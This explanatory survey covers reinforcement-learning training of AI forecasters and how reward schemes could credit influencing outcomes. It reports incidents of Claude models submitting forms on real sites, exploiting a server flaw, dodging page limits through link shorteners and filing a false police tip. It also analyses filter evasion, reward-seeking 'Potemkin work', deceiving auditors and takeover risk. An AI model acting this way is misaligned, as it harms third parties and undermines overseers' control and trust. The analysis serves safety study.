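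Training improved the Brier score of the underlying model, GLM-4.5-Air, from 0.731 to 0.626 on 230 later events. This version of the score is for questions with several possible answers and runs from 0 to 2. The untrained model did not do much better than splitting the probability equally among the answers, which would score 0.771. The trained model roughly matched Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 0.624, but both were well behind historical market prices. *Forecast-Dojo* reports a score of 0.498 for those prices on the same events, and 0.546 for the best of the 12 models it tested.

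A version of AlphaBet trained on only one date per event reached just 0.668. Training on several dates helped early forecasts most, with a benefit of 0.072 for those made more than two weeks ahead and 0.017 for those made in the last three days. Both versions had the same number of updates, but the single-date version practised on about a quarter as many different tasks, so some of the benefit may come from variety rather than from following an event over time.

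### Finding evidence and judging it

A forecaster that does its own research can err by missing relevant evidence or by misjudging the evidence it finds. Ye and colleagues call these the information gap and the reporting gap, and prove that under a proper scoring rule, the avoidable part of the expected error equals the sum of the two gaps.

Suppose the archive for a yes-or-no question contains a report that is equally likely to justify a forecast of 90% or 50%. An agent that misses the report should say 70%, halfway between. Its forecast is then 20 points off in either case, which adds 0.2² = 0.04 to its expected Brier score. This is the information gap. If the agent says 85% instead of 70%, it adds another 0.15² = 0.0225, which is the reporting gap. Even a forecaster with neither gap would have an expected Brier score of 0.17 here, because the event remains uncertain after one has read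 everything.

To measure the two gaps separately, Ye and colleagues saved the articles that AlphaBet and the untrained model had found and gave them to four models that could read them but not search for more. All four, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Terra, forecast better from AlphaBet's articles, by 0.011 to 0.016. When AlphaBet and the untrained model read the same articles, AlphaBet did better by about 0.06. So around four-fifths of the improvement came from better judgement and the rest from better research. AlphaBet still led by 0.035 when neither model had articles, which suggests that much of what it learned was how confident its probabilities should be.

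The proof assumes that the forecaster's behaviour does not affect outcomes, which is true for a closed archive of finished events. A forecaster that could act on an open event could also improve its score by making the event more predictable, which would reduce the 0.17. It could still gain this way after closing both gaps completely.

The forecast must also carry no information about the outcome beyond the evidence the model has read. Ye and colleagues include this condition to rule out leakage, as when a model remembers the answer. Influence would break the same condition, because a forecast that affects an event also helps to predict it. Someone looking only at the records would find an unexplained link between forecast and outcome in both cases, and would need to know the dates to tell which caused the other.

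### Live searches about settled events

Afifi and colleagues kept the live web and tried to block the answers. Their model has up to ten turns on each question. It can run three web searches, read pages, look up old versions of Wikipedia articles, and request financial and economic data that stop at the question's cutoff date. Everything it retrieves must pass three filters:

- a blocklist that excludes prediction-market sites and their known mirrors;
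- a date check that drops later results and deletes lines containing later facts;
- a language model, Claude Haiku, that judges whether each remaining result gives away what happened.

The 2,113 training questions came from Polymarket, with cutoffs 7 to 90 days before resolution. Afifi and colleagues kept only questions whose market price at the cutoff was between 10% and 90%. A forecast earned one minus its Brier score. A rollout that ended without a forecast earned 0.55, less than the 0.75 that a forecast of 50% earns whatever the outcome.

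Training cut the calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128 and the average number of attempted searches per rollout from 3.8 to 2.25. The share of questions the model answered rose from 79% to nearly 100%. Afifi and colleagues think the model searches less because it repeats searches less often after an empty or filtered result and reasons more from the information it already has.

The accuracy results are less impressive than the calibration results. The trained model beat Claude Opus 4.5 and three other large models, but its error was slightly higher than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time. Market prices scored 0.189, and all the models scored between 0.186 and 0.215 when the researchers let them see those prices. For these questions, then, the most useful evidence on the web was other people's forecasts, and none of the models could make up for the lack of them by searching.

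In one published rollout, the trained model forecast whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June 2026, with a cutoff of 11 June. It began at 15% and fell to 8% while searching for outdated news about the 2024 election campaign. It then found an Al Jazeera article from April 2026 about negotiations between the two countries and raised its forecast to 75%. After reading the article and checking it against the question's rules, which required Trump to attend in person, it submitted 20%. The question resolved as no. The language-model filter rejected two pages during the search, one of them linked to an article from August 2024, well before the cutoff, so the filters can remove legitimate evidence.

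The filters mostly control what the model receives from the web. Apart from the blocklist, they do little to limit how its requests affect the websites that receive them. The model could therefore affect real websites, but not the outcomes it was forecasting, which were already on record.

Training in this arrangement could reward getting past the filters. A rollout that found the recorded answer could state it with near certainty and score almost a full point, compared with about 0.75 for rollouts that stayed near 50%. GRPO would then reinforce whatever method had got past the filters. The fall in searches is some evidence against this, since a model looking for leaks would presumably search more.

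### Levy's cached internet

After the thesis, Levy built a much fuller imitation of the web for training, which he calls a cached internet. Its search tool covers Wikipedia and a news archive. Requests for web pages return old copies from the Wayback Machine, a public web archive. Data on search trends and financial prices stop at the question's date. Levy reports no sign that the model detects that it is working with a past version of the web.

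Levy used this environment to train DeepSeek V3.1, an open-weight model, and tested it on 100 resolved questions from a spring 2026 Metaculus tournament for AI forecasters. Its scores improved steadily with training and overtook those of larger commercial models. The gains from training with as few as three tool calls per question carried over to tests with ten, which is useful because longer rollouts take more compute to train on.

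In March 2026, Levy entered one version of the model in Metaculus competitions, where it won a few hundred dollars. The winnings are weak evidence of its rank, but they show that skills learned on archived pages carry over to open questions. Levy also found that the model forecast better with simple live tools than with the archived ones used in training. The best competing systems, which combine elaborate research software with forecasts from several models, were still ahead.

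A model that searches an archived copy of the web during training cannot affect the outcomes of its training questions. It could affect outcomes when it uses live web tools in a tournament, because the events have not happened yet and the websites it visits may include the one that will settle the question.

### What each arrangement would reward

| Arrangement | Example | What the model's actions can change | Can they change the scored outcome? | What training could credit |
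|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed archive, settled events | AlphaBet | Nothing outside the system | No | Better research and better judgement |
| Live web, settled events | Afifi and colleagues | Live websites | No | The same, plus getting past the filters |
| Live web, open questions | Levy's tournament entry | Live websites and possibly the event or its official record | Yes, in principle | Nothing while the model stays fixed; possibly influence if results feed back into training |

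Levy entered the model in the competitions and did not train it further on the results. If one of its actions had affected an event, the tournament score would have improved, but the model would not have learned from it. That would change if a developer used the scores to update the model or to choose among versions.

Scoring every rollout against one shared outcome normally gives no extra credit to a rollout that influences the event. With research tools, this protection is incomplete, because only the rollout that influenced the event has that action in its context and can adjust its forecast to match. Suppose 16 rollouts start from a 70% chance. One takes an action that raises the chance to 95% and reports 95%, while the other 15 report 70%. The expected Brier score is 0.0475 for the one that acted and 0.11 for the rest. All 16 share the same outcome, so the gap comes from the adjusted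 forecast. GRPO would still reinforce everything in the better rollout, including the action.

This calculation applies to live training with search, in which real results update the model. None of the three systems here trained that way.

### When a reading tool can write

A tool that opens web pages can sometimes change things on a website, though builders tend to think of search and page-reading tools as read-only. By convention, a request to open a page only retrieves it, but websites don't have to follow this convention. Many accept form entries as part of a web address, so opening the right address submits the form. Opening a link in an email can confirm a registration or cancel a subscription. A tool that operates a full browser can also press any button on the page.

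An account lets a model do more, such as vote in a poll, post a comment or edit a wiki. Levy's tools come with their own access keys, partly so that the model does not have to create its own accounts. Code is the most open-ended tool, because a program with a network connection can send messages, publish files or place orders, even if the builder meant it for something else. AlphaBet's Python tool has no network connection, so it can do none of these things.

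Even a forecaster that only reads the web can affect some of the outcomes it predicts. If the question is how many times people will download a program or view a video, the forecaster's own downloads and views add to the count. A few extra would rarely matter, but a training run makes thousands of rollouts, and some of these counts are small.

Models with web access sometimes take actions on websites when they should only read them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its Claude models submitted a sensitive form on a real website, exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, and worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. In others, Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits on its page-reading tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic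 judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes the best-known case. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it came to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It filled in a form suggesting that it might have information about one of them. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

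None of these cases is evidence that forecasters try to change outcomes. In the Philadelphia case, the model's task was to do things on web pages, and no forecast depended on the result. Anthropic describes most of the behaviour as persistence, meaning that a model works around an obstacle when it can't complete a task as given.

A persistent forecaster would mostly go too far in search of information. The link-shortening cases closely resemble the live-retrieval setup, because a blocklist that checks only the address would not recognise a prediction-market site behind a shortened link. A forecaster that learned this trick would be cheating by using blocked evidence, not trying to influence events. It might still submit a form or open an account while searching, and on a question that hasn't resolved yet, that could have consequences that nobody, including the model, intended.

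Training on an archive never penalises such side effects, and if the archive imitates the web convincingly, nothing would lead the model to behave differently when the tools become real. Making the difference obvious might not be enough. In a cybersecurity exercise that Anthropic re-examined in September 2026, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions after researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real.

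### Is a read-only forecaster safer than an agent?

Levy argues that training AI to forecast is safer than making it ever more capable of acting. The forecaster he has in mind has no connection to the outside world and only reads until it gives its final answer. Its training has consistently rewarded it only for being right about what will happen.

A rough calculation supports the claim about acting. Suppose people respond weakly to a published forecast, so that each extra percentage point raises the event's chance by 0.02 points. If the honest forecast is 90%, the best-scoring one is about 90.8%, and the exaggeration improves the expected Brier score by less than 0.0001. An agent that could raise the event's chance from 90% to 95%, and then report 95%, would improve its score by 0.0425, several hundred times as much. The agent's strategy would also be far easier to learn in training, because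 its gain would be detectable after a few dozen questions, whereas luck in individual outcomes would hide the smaller gain even over millions.

The air gap doesn't stop the final answer from influencing events, however, and the more useful a forecaster is, the more people will act on its forecasts. Levy hopes that people will use forecasts to make better decisions, and his training questions included personal ones about whether someone would regret a choice. Someone who reads such a forecast before choosing will both make the choice and later settle the question. A confident prediction of regret could put them off a good decision or spoil their enjoyment of it. The assumption of weak influence looks wrong here, as it does for the bank run.

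The simplicity of the reward is also limited reassurance, because on open questions a forecaster can earn the same reward by predicting an outcome or by influencing it. Levy's argument therefore holds only if the training questions are already settled and the tools are read-only. His own training used settled questions.

A forecaster that only reads and answers questions can still become part of an agent if somebody builds it into a larger system. For example, a program could query the forecaster for the likely result of each of a hundred possible actions and then carry out the most promising one.

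Competition is probably the hardest problem for the proposal. Levy's results show that live tools produce better forecasts than archived ones, and his tournament entry used live tools. A developer who wants the best score therefore has a reason to remove the air gap, at least for research. One compromise is to have a separate system gather evidence and pass it to an isolated forecaster, much as Mantic's research agents did before training began. The research system could still have side effects, but forecasting rewards would not train it to cause them. However, the forecaster could not search for anything the research system missed, which is the limitation that led Levy to put search inside training.

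## FutureWorld and repeated retraining: learning from events that had not yet happened

*FutureWorld*, which researchers at Beijing's Zhongguancun Academy and several Chinese universities released in April 2026, describes a system that trains a model every day on the results of its own live forecasts. None of the systems described so far did this. Because the outcome comes after the rollout, an action the model takes during the rollout could in principle change the outcome and therefore the reward.

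### One day in FutureWorld

Software collects upcoming events from 72 websites and uses templates to turn each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether the next day's highest temperature in Dallas will be between 84 and 85°F. A language model rejects questions that are unimportant, unsafe to release, or impossible to settle with public evidence, which leaves about 2,047 a day. The software sorts these by subject, groups those with similar meanings, and keeps one from each group, 500 in all.

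The rest of the cycle takes just over a day:

1. At 20:00, the model receives the 500 questions, which should all have answers by the next day. It makes four rollouts on each and must search the web at least once before giving a probability.
2. The system stores every rollout, including the searches and the forecast, and leaves the reward blank.
3. At 20:30 the next day, programs written for the individual sources look up the answers.
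4. The system fills in the rewards. A forecast earns its negative Brier score, and a rollout without a valid probability earns −1.
5. GRPO updates the model on the completed rollouts.

On this timetable, the model receives each batch of questions half an hour before the previous day's answers arrive, so its forecasts are always one update behind. This is live training, because the model made the stored forecasts before the outcomes occurred, although the researchers call the last step "replaying" the rollouts.

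Over five days, an average of 35.65% of the questions had no usable answer at 20:30, because the source published late or the organisers postponed or cancelled the event. The system permanently discards these questions, which leaves about 320 questions and 1,290 rollouts a day for training. Discarding them could also teach the model to underestimate delays. For example, if a vote is postponed by a week, the system can discard a question about whether the bill will pass that day, although the answer is no.

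FutureWorld trained three small open models for eight days and saved a copy of each one every day. Two were Qwen models with 3 and 4 billion parameters, and the third was a DeepSeek model with 8 billion. Afterwards, all the saved copies and the untrained originals forecast the same 500 questions on the same day. Accuracy, Brier score and calibration generally improved with more days of training, and the gains appeared in most subject areas. The trained models also did better than the originals on a separate daily benchmark that included multiple-choice and numerical questions, and sometimes beat GPT-5.4 with web search.

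The comparison between copies is fair because they all forecast with the same day's news. It is less clear what they learned, because the system does not block prediction-market sites, and a model could improve by learning to find a market price and repeat it. In the experiment by Afifi and colleagues, market prices were more accurate than any model's own research. The FutureWorld researchers also did not train a model on a similar number of old questions, so the results cannot show that models learn more from live outcomes than from archived ones. The wins over GPT-5.4 are weak evidence, because that model's daily score ranged from about 22 to 47 out of 100 over four days in May.

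### What leaves the system

FutureWorld clearly meets the timing condition, one of the three conditions for influence to be rewarded, because 24 and a half hours pass between the forecast and the scoring.

The model has almost no way to influence the outcomes it predicts. The system stores the forecasts for scoring, and the researchers describe no step that shows them to anyone who might act on them. The model's only tool is Google search, run through a service called Serper. It has no browser, no accounts and no way to run code, so all it sends out is the text of its searches. With four rollouts for each of 500 questions, each model makes at least 2,000 searches a day. These might slightly affect the answer to a question about how often people search for a topic, but not one about the weather in Dallas. The model is therefore very unlikely to have influenced outcomes in the eight-day experiment,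 and none of the reported results suggest that it did.

The model could influence the events it forecasts more easily if the developers made a modest change to the system, such as publishing the forecasts or replacing the search tool with a full browser to improve the model's research. How the training method assigns credit would then matter a great deal.

### How GRPO assigns credit when rollouts share an outcome

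FutureWorld scores four rollouts against a single answer. Suppose one of them takes an action that raises an event's chance from 70% to 90%, and all four still forecast 70%. All four earn the same reward whether or not the event happens, so each has an advantage of zero and training does not reinforce the action.

The rollout that acts gets credit only if its forecast also fits the changed event better than the other forecasts. For example, it might forecast 90% while the others stay at 70%.

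| True chance of the event | Expected loss of the 90% forecast | Expected loss of the 70% forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.13 |

If the action has no effect, the acting rollout does worse than the others by 0.04 because it is overconfident. If the action raises the chance to 90%, the acting rollout does better by 0.04. They break even at 80%, midway between the two forecasts. In general, for forecasts a and b and a true chance q, the difference in expected loss is

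(a − b)(a + b − 2q),

which is zero when q is the average of a and b.

A model therefore gains only if it both acts on the event and raises its forecast. Acting alone doesn't increase its reward, and raising the forecast alone lowers it. Xu and colleagues note that rewards based only on outcomes give weak credit to individual steps, since one number covers the whole rollout, and this would slow the learning further. A capable model faces a lower barrier, because if it already understands how its action will affect the event, it will adjust its forecast without any training.

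Some other training methods lack this protection. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) compares each reward with a learned baseline, a second model's estimate of the expected reward. For a 70% forecast of an event with a 70% chance, an accurate baseline is −0.21. If a rollout raises the chance to 90% and still forecasts 70%, its expected reward is −0.13. That is 0.08 above the baseline, so training reinforces the action even though the forecast did not change. If several rollouts share the outcome, the others receive the same bonus, but only when one of the group has acted. A rollout that acts receives it every time, so acting still earns more reward on average.

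The methods differ most for small pushes. The table assumes that the acting rollout's forecast matches the new chance, while the other rollouts and the learned baseline still reflect a chance of 70%.

| Chance after the action | Expected gain over a learned baseline | Expected lead over rollouts that share the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 71% | 0.004 | 0.0001 |
| 75% | 0.023 | 0.0025 |
| 90% | 0.120 | 0.0400 |

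The lead is the square of the push, so sharing an outcome removes almost all the credit for a one-point push but leaves a third of it for a 20-point push. (GRPO's average includes the acting rollout itself, which cuts the lead by a further quarter in a group of four.)

Dividing by the standard deviation, as standard GRPO does, weakens the protection. With one rollout at 90% and three at 70%, the division gives the 90% rollout an advantage of +1.73 if the event happens and −1.73 if it does not. Training then favours that rollout on average whenever the event's true chance is above 50%, instead of above 80%. At a true chance of 70%, its average advantage would be 0.69 even if its action had done nothing, and an action that raised the chance to 90% would double that to 1.39. FutureWorld describes its method simply as GRPO, so it may have kept the division. Calibration improved over the eight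 days, which suggests that any distortion was not severe in that time.

The same reasoning applies to influence through publication. Suppose FutureWorld published the average of its four forecasts for the fundraising campaign, whose chance of success is 0.5 + 0.3p when someone publishes a forecast p. An average of 87.5% gives the best expected score, and the campaign then succeeds 76% of the time. But a forecast of 85% is closer to 76% than a forecast of 90%, so training favours the lower one. The average keeps falling until it reaches 71.4%, where forecasts slightly above and slightly below it do equally well. With a shared outcome, GRPO without the division therefore moves the model to the self-consistent forecast and removes the incentive to exaggerate.

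Testing the saved copies on the same questions on the same day gives similar protection, because if one copy changed an outcome, it would change for all the copies. A developer who tested each copy on a different day's questions might keep the one that had influenced events most.

### Echo: live questions without outcome rewards

Echo, a forecasting system from the Beijing company UniPat AI, also trains on events that have not happened yet, but it does not reward the model for the outcome. When it announced the EchoZ-1.0 model in April 2026, the company explained that it evaluates the quality of the reasoning without waiting for the result, partly to avoid rewarding lucky guesses (UniPat AI, 2026).

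The company scores the reasoning with rubrics, which are lists of grading criteria. According to Machine Heart's *Echo*, language models propose the rubrics, which award 1 to 5 points for things such as identifying outside events that could trigger a change. For each subject, the company then looks for the rubrics whose rankings of forecasting models best match rankings based on real outcomes. The politics rubric has 20 criteria, including whether the forecaster treated the absence of expected news as evidence and whether it distinguished officials' social-media posts from their decisions.

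Echo has much more opportunity than FutureWorld to influence events. UniPat AI publishes EchoZ's forecasts, and it reports in a company announcement carried by ohsem.me (2026) that five EchoZ agents ran autonomously on Polymarket for a week. Readers could act on the forecasts, and the agents' trades could move prices. But changing an outcome cannot raise a score the grader has already given, so this training does not directly reward influence.

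Training could still slightly and indirectly reward influencing events, because real outcomes help to choose the rubrics. If models that influenced events rose in the outcome-based ranking, the search might favour their style of reasoning. But the ranking compares models only on the same question at the same time, so a shift in the outcome would help every model with a similar forecast.

The evidence that EchoZ forecasts well is limited. On UniPat AI's own leaderboard, it had an Elo rating of 1034.2, against 1032.2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the usual Elo scale, a two-point lead means winning about 50.3% of comparisons. Four of the five agents made money, but one week of trading is weak evidence of skill.

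Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, tested a similar idea and reported it in more detail. They first examined 150 rollouts on 30 live Polymarket questions, where rollouts with reasoning errors picked the right answer about as often as those without. They then trained DeepForecaster, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model that periodically writes up its evidence and current probability, clears everything else from its working text, and continues from these notes. Another language model, which isn't shown the outcome, grades each stage on the searches, the evidence, the inferences, the probability and the accuracy of the notes, and gives −1 for fabricated facts.

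On 126 Polymarket questions, the PPO-trained model had a Brier score of 0.147, compared with 0.221 for the original model and 0.134 for market prices. Most of the improvement came before the PPO training, which used a rubric. The note-taking system alone lowered the score to 0.193, and training the model to imitate example rollouts lowered it further to 0.162. Because PPO uses a learned baseline, it would reward the model for influencing events if the reward depended on their outcomes, but here the reward does not.

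FutureWorld objects that what a rubric rewards in training differs from what a forecaster is for. The model may learn to write reasoning that scores well without forecasting any better. Rubrics therefore replace an incentive to influence events with an incentive to score well with a grader. For a forecaster with access to the real world, that is probably an improvement, because the harm from fooling a grader is mostly limited to worse forecasts.

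### Retraining on outcomes that earlier forecasts shaped

Published forecasts can also affect later versions of a model through retraining. A developer publishes forecasts, records what happens, trains a new version on the results and publishes again. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) analyses this cycle and calls it repeated risk minimization.

Suppose a developer's first model forecasts a 50% chance of success for every fundraising campaign, and each new version learns the success rate that followed the previous version's forecasts.

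| Version | Published forecast | Resulting success rate | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.650 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.650 | 0.695 | 0.214 |
| 3 | 0.695 | 0.709 | 0.207 |
| 4 | 0.709 | 0.713 | 0.205 |
| Limit | 0.714 | 0.714 | 0.204 |

The forecasts approach 71.4%, with each round of retraining closing 70% of the remaining gap. They never continue towards 87.5%, although that forecast would score better, at 0.194, because each round treats the recorded outcomes as fixed.

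*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) gives a general version. If the average outcome is s + βp, where p is the forecast, s is the part of the outcome that does not depend on the forecast, and β is the strength of the feedback, the stable forecast is s/(1 − β). Retraining converges to it whenever β is between −1 and 1. If β is negative, as when publishing a forecast makes the event less likely, the forecasts alternate above and below the stable forecast as they converge.

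Repeated retraining converges to an honest forecast, but it also widens the differences between campaigns. Suppose a weaker type of campaign has s = 0.4 instead of 0.5. If forecasts had no influence, the two types would differ by 10 percentage points. After repeated retraining, they settle at 57.1% and 71.4%, more than 14 points apart, because donors keep responding to forecasts that favour the stronger type.

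Hardt also shows how to measure the feedback from two consecutive retrainings. In the table, the forecast rises by 0.15 and then by 0.045, so β is 0.045/0.15, or 0.3. The developer can then calculate s and the limit without running any more rounds. The method uses records that the developer already has, but it needs a lot of data. With 1,000 campaigns in each round, the estimate of 0.3 would have a standard error of about 0.14. The method also fails if donors' behaviour changes between rounds for reasons other than the forecasts.

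A similar loop can form without retraining. *When Prediction Shapes the Future* (2026) points out that an agent may store outcomes in its memory and use them in many later forecasts. If one of the agent's own forecasts affected an outcome and the memory doesn't record this, the agent will treat that outcome as independent evidence each time.

### Drifting towards a forecast and steering the outcome

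Perdomo and colleagues distinguish between two properties that a forecast can have. A forecast is performatively stable if no other forecast would score better on the outcomes that follow its publication. It is performatively optimal if no other forecast would score better even after allowing for the different outcomes that each would produce. The fundraising campaign is a case of an example of theirs, a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Write b for the strength of the influence and μ for the amount by which the event's chance exceeds 50% when the published forecast is 50%. Then

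stable forecast = 0.5 + μ/(1 − b),

optimal forecast = 0.5 + μ/(1 − 2b).

With μ = 0.15 and b = 0.3, these give 71.4% and 87.5%.

Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that finding the two forecasts takes different information. A developer can check whether 71.4% is stable by publishing it and seeing how often campaigns succeed, but checking whether 87.5% is optimal also requires knowing what would have happened under other forecasts. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) therefore proposes estimating how outcomes respond to predictions, then choosing the prediction with the best expected score. The method is meant to reduce error where predictions unavoidably affect people. In a forecasting system, it would mean choosing forecasts partly for their effect on events.

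Miller and colleagues also prove that a stable prediction can have the worst possible score. This can happen with the Brier score. Suppose publishing a forecast p gives an event a chance of 0.2 + 0.6p. The only stable forecast is 50%, with an expected score of 0.25, and every other forecast scores better. Publishing 0% makes the chance 20%, and publishing 100% makes it 80%, and both have an expected score of 0.20. Under repeated retraining, the forecast would drift to 50% and stay there. A forecaster rewarded for steering would move to 0% or 100%, and the score would not favor one over the other.

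A developer can start selecting for forecasts that influence events without changing the training method. For example, it could publish bold forecasts one month and cautious ones the next, then keep whichever style scored better.

Drifting can still do harm. In a later paper, Perdomo proves that accurate forecasts of social events are always achievable, however strongly the forecasts affect the events, but that they are often undesirable. The bank run described earlier has self-consistent forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90%. If readers' fear rises with the published forecast, retraining moves the forecast away from 60%, so a forecaster that starts at 59% drifts down to 10% and one that starts at 61% drifts up to 90%. No version is rewarded for causing a run, and each learns accurately from the outcomes before it, but a two-point difference in the starting forecast determines whether the bank will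 probably fail.

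## Recursive forecasting: rewarding a forecast by the model's own later forecast

FutureWorld's questions settle within a day, but many useful questions take months. Grading the reasoning with a rubric avoids the wait, as Chai and colleagues point out, but it can teach a model to write forecasts that merely look good.

In *Recursive forecasting*, published by the AI-safety organisation Redwood Research in April 2026, Arun proposes rewarding each forecast for how well it predicts the model's own next forecast, and scoring only the last forecast against the real result. Arun credits most of the ideas to a colleague, Alex Mallen. Arun reports no experiments, and no later test of the proposal seems to have appeared.

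### A three-month question in monthly steps

In Arun's example, set in 2032, an imaginary model called Requiem makes excellent one-week and two-week forecasts, and its one-month forecasts beat those of the best humans. On 7 August, its developers ask it about the presidential election on 7 November. The answer is more polished than Requiem's short-range forecasts, but events soon diverge from it, even on points that Requiem should have been able to predict.

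The fault lies in how the developers trained Requiem. They always gave the reward soon after the answer, so only forecasts that settled within about a month could be rewarded for accuracy. For questions that took longer to settle, another model judged the answer immediately. As a result, Requiem learned to make accurate short-term forecasts and long-term forecasts that impressed the judge.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* defines a reward-seeker as a model that wants a high reward for its current task. Fitness-seekers are a wider family that also includes models that want to be deployed. Recursive forecasting is for myopic fitness-seekers, which care only about what happens to them soon. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that such models will do "Potemkin work", which passes the checks they expect but may otherwise be poor.

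The proposal breaks the election question into steps short enough for Requiem to care about:

1. On 7 August, the developers ask what Requiem will forecast on 7 September about its 7 October forecast of the election.
2. On 7 September, they ask what it will forecast on 7 October. The answer determines the reward for the August forecast.
3. On 7 October, they ask who will win. The answer determines the reward for the September forecast.
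4. On 7 November, the result determines the reward for the October forecast.

A model that optimized only for the coming week would need 13 weekly steps instead of three monthly ones. A reader's comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *higher order forecasts* describes a similar chain of yearly forecasts for questions about 2050.

Replay training also lets a model practise on long questions, but the time since its training text ended limits how long they can be. A model whose training text ended a year ago can train on three-month questions from that year, but not on questions that take two years to settle. Paleka and colleagues add that training on questions in date order still does not properly simulate predicting events further ahead.

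### The link to temporal-difference learning

The scheme closely resembles temporal-difference (TD) learning, a method for learning from successive predictions. *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) gives the example of a weather forecaster who predicts every day whether it will rain on Saturday. If the forecast is 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday, a TD method raises the forecast for days like Monday without waiting for Saturday.

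At each step, the update rule changes the estimate V(s) by

α × (r + γV(s′) − V(s)).

Here V(s) is the estimate for the present situation, s, and V(s′) is the estimate for the next one, s′. The immediate reward is r, the discount on later rewards is γ, and the learning rate is α. In the election chain, s is 7 August and s′ is 7 September. The outcome is not yet known, so r is 0, and later rewards are not discounted, so γ is 1. The rule therefore moves the August forecast a fraction α of the way towards the September one.

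Suppose α is 0.1 and the candidate wins after these made-up forecasts:

| Date | Forecast | Target | Squared error | Forecast after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | 50% | 60%, the September forecast | 0.01 | 51% |
| 7 September | 60% | 80%, the October forecast | 0.04 | 62% |
| 7 October | 80% | 100%, the candidate's win | 0.04 | 82% |

Using the win as the target for all three forecasts would have moved the August forecast to 55%. Under the TD rule, the win would at first change only the October forecast. It would affect the September forecast after a second, similar election and the August forecast after a third.

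In return for this delay, the model's reward depends less on luck. Suppose that on 7 September the model expects its October forecast to be either 80% or 40%, with equal probability, depending on a televised debate. Its honest forecast is then 60%, which has an expected squared error of 0.04 against the October forecast and 0.24 against the result. Reporting 70% instead would add 0.01 to either error, so scoring against the October forecast penalizes a bad forecast just as much while removing most of the noise.

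Sutton illustrates the point with a board game. A new position leads to one that usually loses, but this time the player wins by luck. A method that learns from the result would rate the new position as winning, whereas a TD method would rate it as bad. The drawback of TD methods, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, is bias, because the learner's target is its own estimate, which may be wrong.

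In the closest experiment with language-model forecasters, Levy rewarded small models for matching current market prices. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, ended up closer to those prices than Claude Sonnet 3.5. This suggests that a model can learn from another forecast instead of an outcome. Levy's targets came from other people, but in the recursive scheme the target is the model's own forecast from a month later. Market prices can contain errors from herding and thin trading, as Xu and colleagues note, while a chain of the model's own forecasts would contain the model's errors.

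### Why an honest forecast should score best

Arun mainly wants to get a model to use abilities it already has, and the scheme might work before any training. The developers would explain to the model how the rewards work and why honesty leads to higher reward.

The October forecast is scored against the election result, so the honest probability scores best. The September forecast scores best if it equals the average of the possible October forecasts. If those are honest, their average is also the honest probability in September, as with the 80% and 40% that average to 60%. The same reasoning then applies to August. If the model can predict in August that it will make a particular mistake in September, it should also expect to correct that mistake by then, because the mistake would lower its reward. This assumes that the later model is equally good at spotting the mistake.

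The argument can fail if the model has other motives. Suppose the model favors optimistic answers and adds 5 percentage points to whatever it expects the next answer to be. If the honest forecast is 60%, it will say 65% in October. In September it will expect that 65% and say 70%, and in August it will say 75%. A direct question in August would have produced only 65%. Arun calculates that such a bias grows by equal steps under the Brier score but exponentially under the log score. Ignorance about elections does not accumulate this way. Training would also push against the bias, because each link exposes a gap between one forecast and the next.

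The scheme also depends on the model pursuing reward. If Requiem aimed only to please whoever asked the question, a reward given a month later would not change its answer.

### Conditions for the scheme to work

The last forecast must be scored against a trustworthy result. Otherwise, the model could be rewarded for predicting anything, as long as its forecasts agreed. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, analyse a market that pays people according to a later participant's forecast and never uses the real outcome. They prove that if everyone gives the same report regardless of evidence, nobody can gain by being the only one to report differently. They propose paying only for improvements on the previous forecast, so that repeating it earns nothing.

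A developer might also lose control of the reward before the question settles. If the question is whether AI systems will seize power, the forecaster may expect those systems to control later rewards and so give the answer those systems would prefer. Arun therefore recommends the method mainly for questions that will settle well before any takeover. Developers could ask about early warning signs, such as the failure of safety controls, instead of the takeover itself if those signs would appear early enough.

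Even when the developer is in control, the measurement can be a poor proxy for the truth. Arun imagines asking a forecaster which auditing technique will best detect misaligned AI, then settling the question by testing the techniques on models that researchers deliberately made misaligned. The forecaster would be rewarded for recommending a technique that does well on those models, even if that technique misses real misalignment.

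The model must also believe the reward will come. If it thinks the question is only a test, it may go back to writing whatever looks good today. Arun thinks this could be a serious problem for developers who have no record of keeping promises to models, though occasional rewards might work almost as well as guaranteed ones.

Arun warns against training another AI to get favorable forecasts. If developers rewarded a system whenever the forecaster predicted it would pass a future audit, the system could learn to deceive the auditors.

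### What influence would earn at each link

In a chain, a forecaster can gain by changing the event, the evidence the next forecaster will see, or the next forecaster's answer. The September forecast above shows how this differs from ordinary scoring. The table gives the expected squared error of each strategy, where lower is better.

| What the model does in September | Error against the October forecast | Error against the election result |
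|---|---|---|
| Takes no action and reports 60% | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Gets the debate postponed until after 7 October and reports 60% | 0 | 0.24 |
| Plants false evidence that makes the October forecast 80%, and reports 80% | 0 | 0.28 |
| Raises the candidate's real chance to a steady 95% and reports 95% | 0 | 0.0475 |

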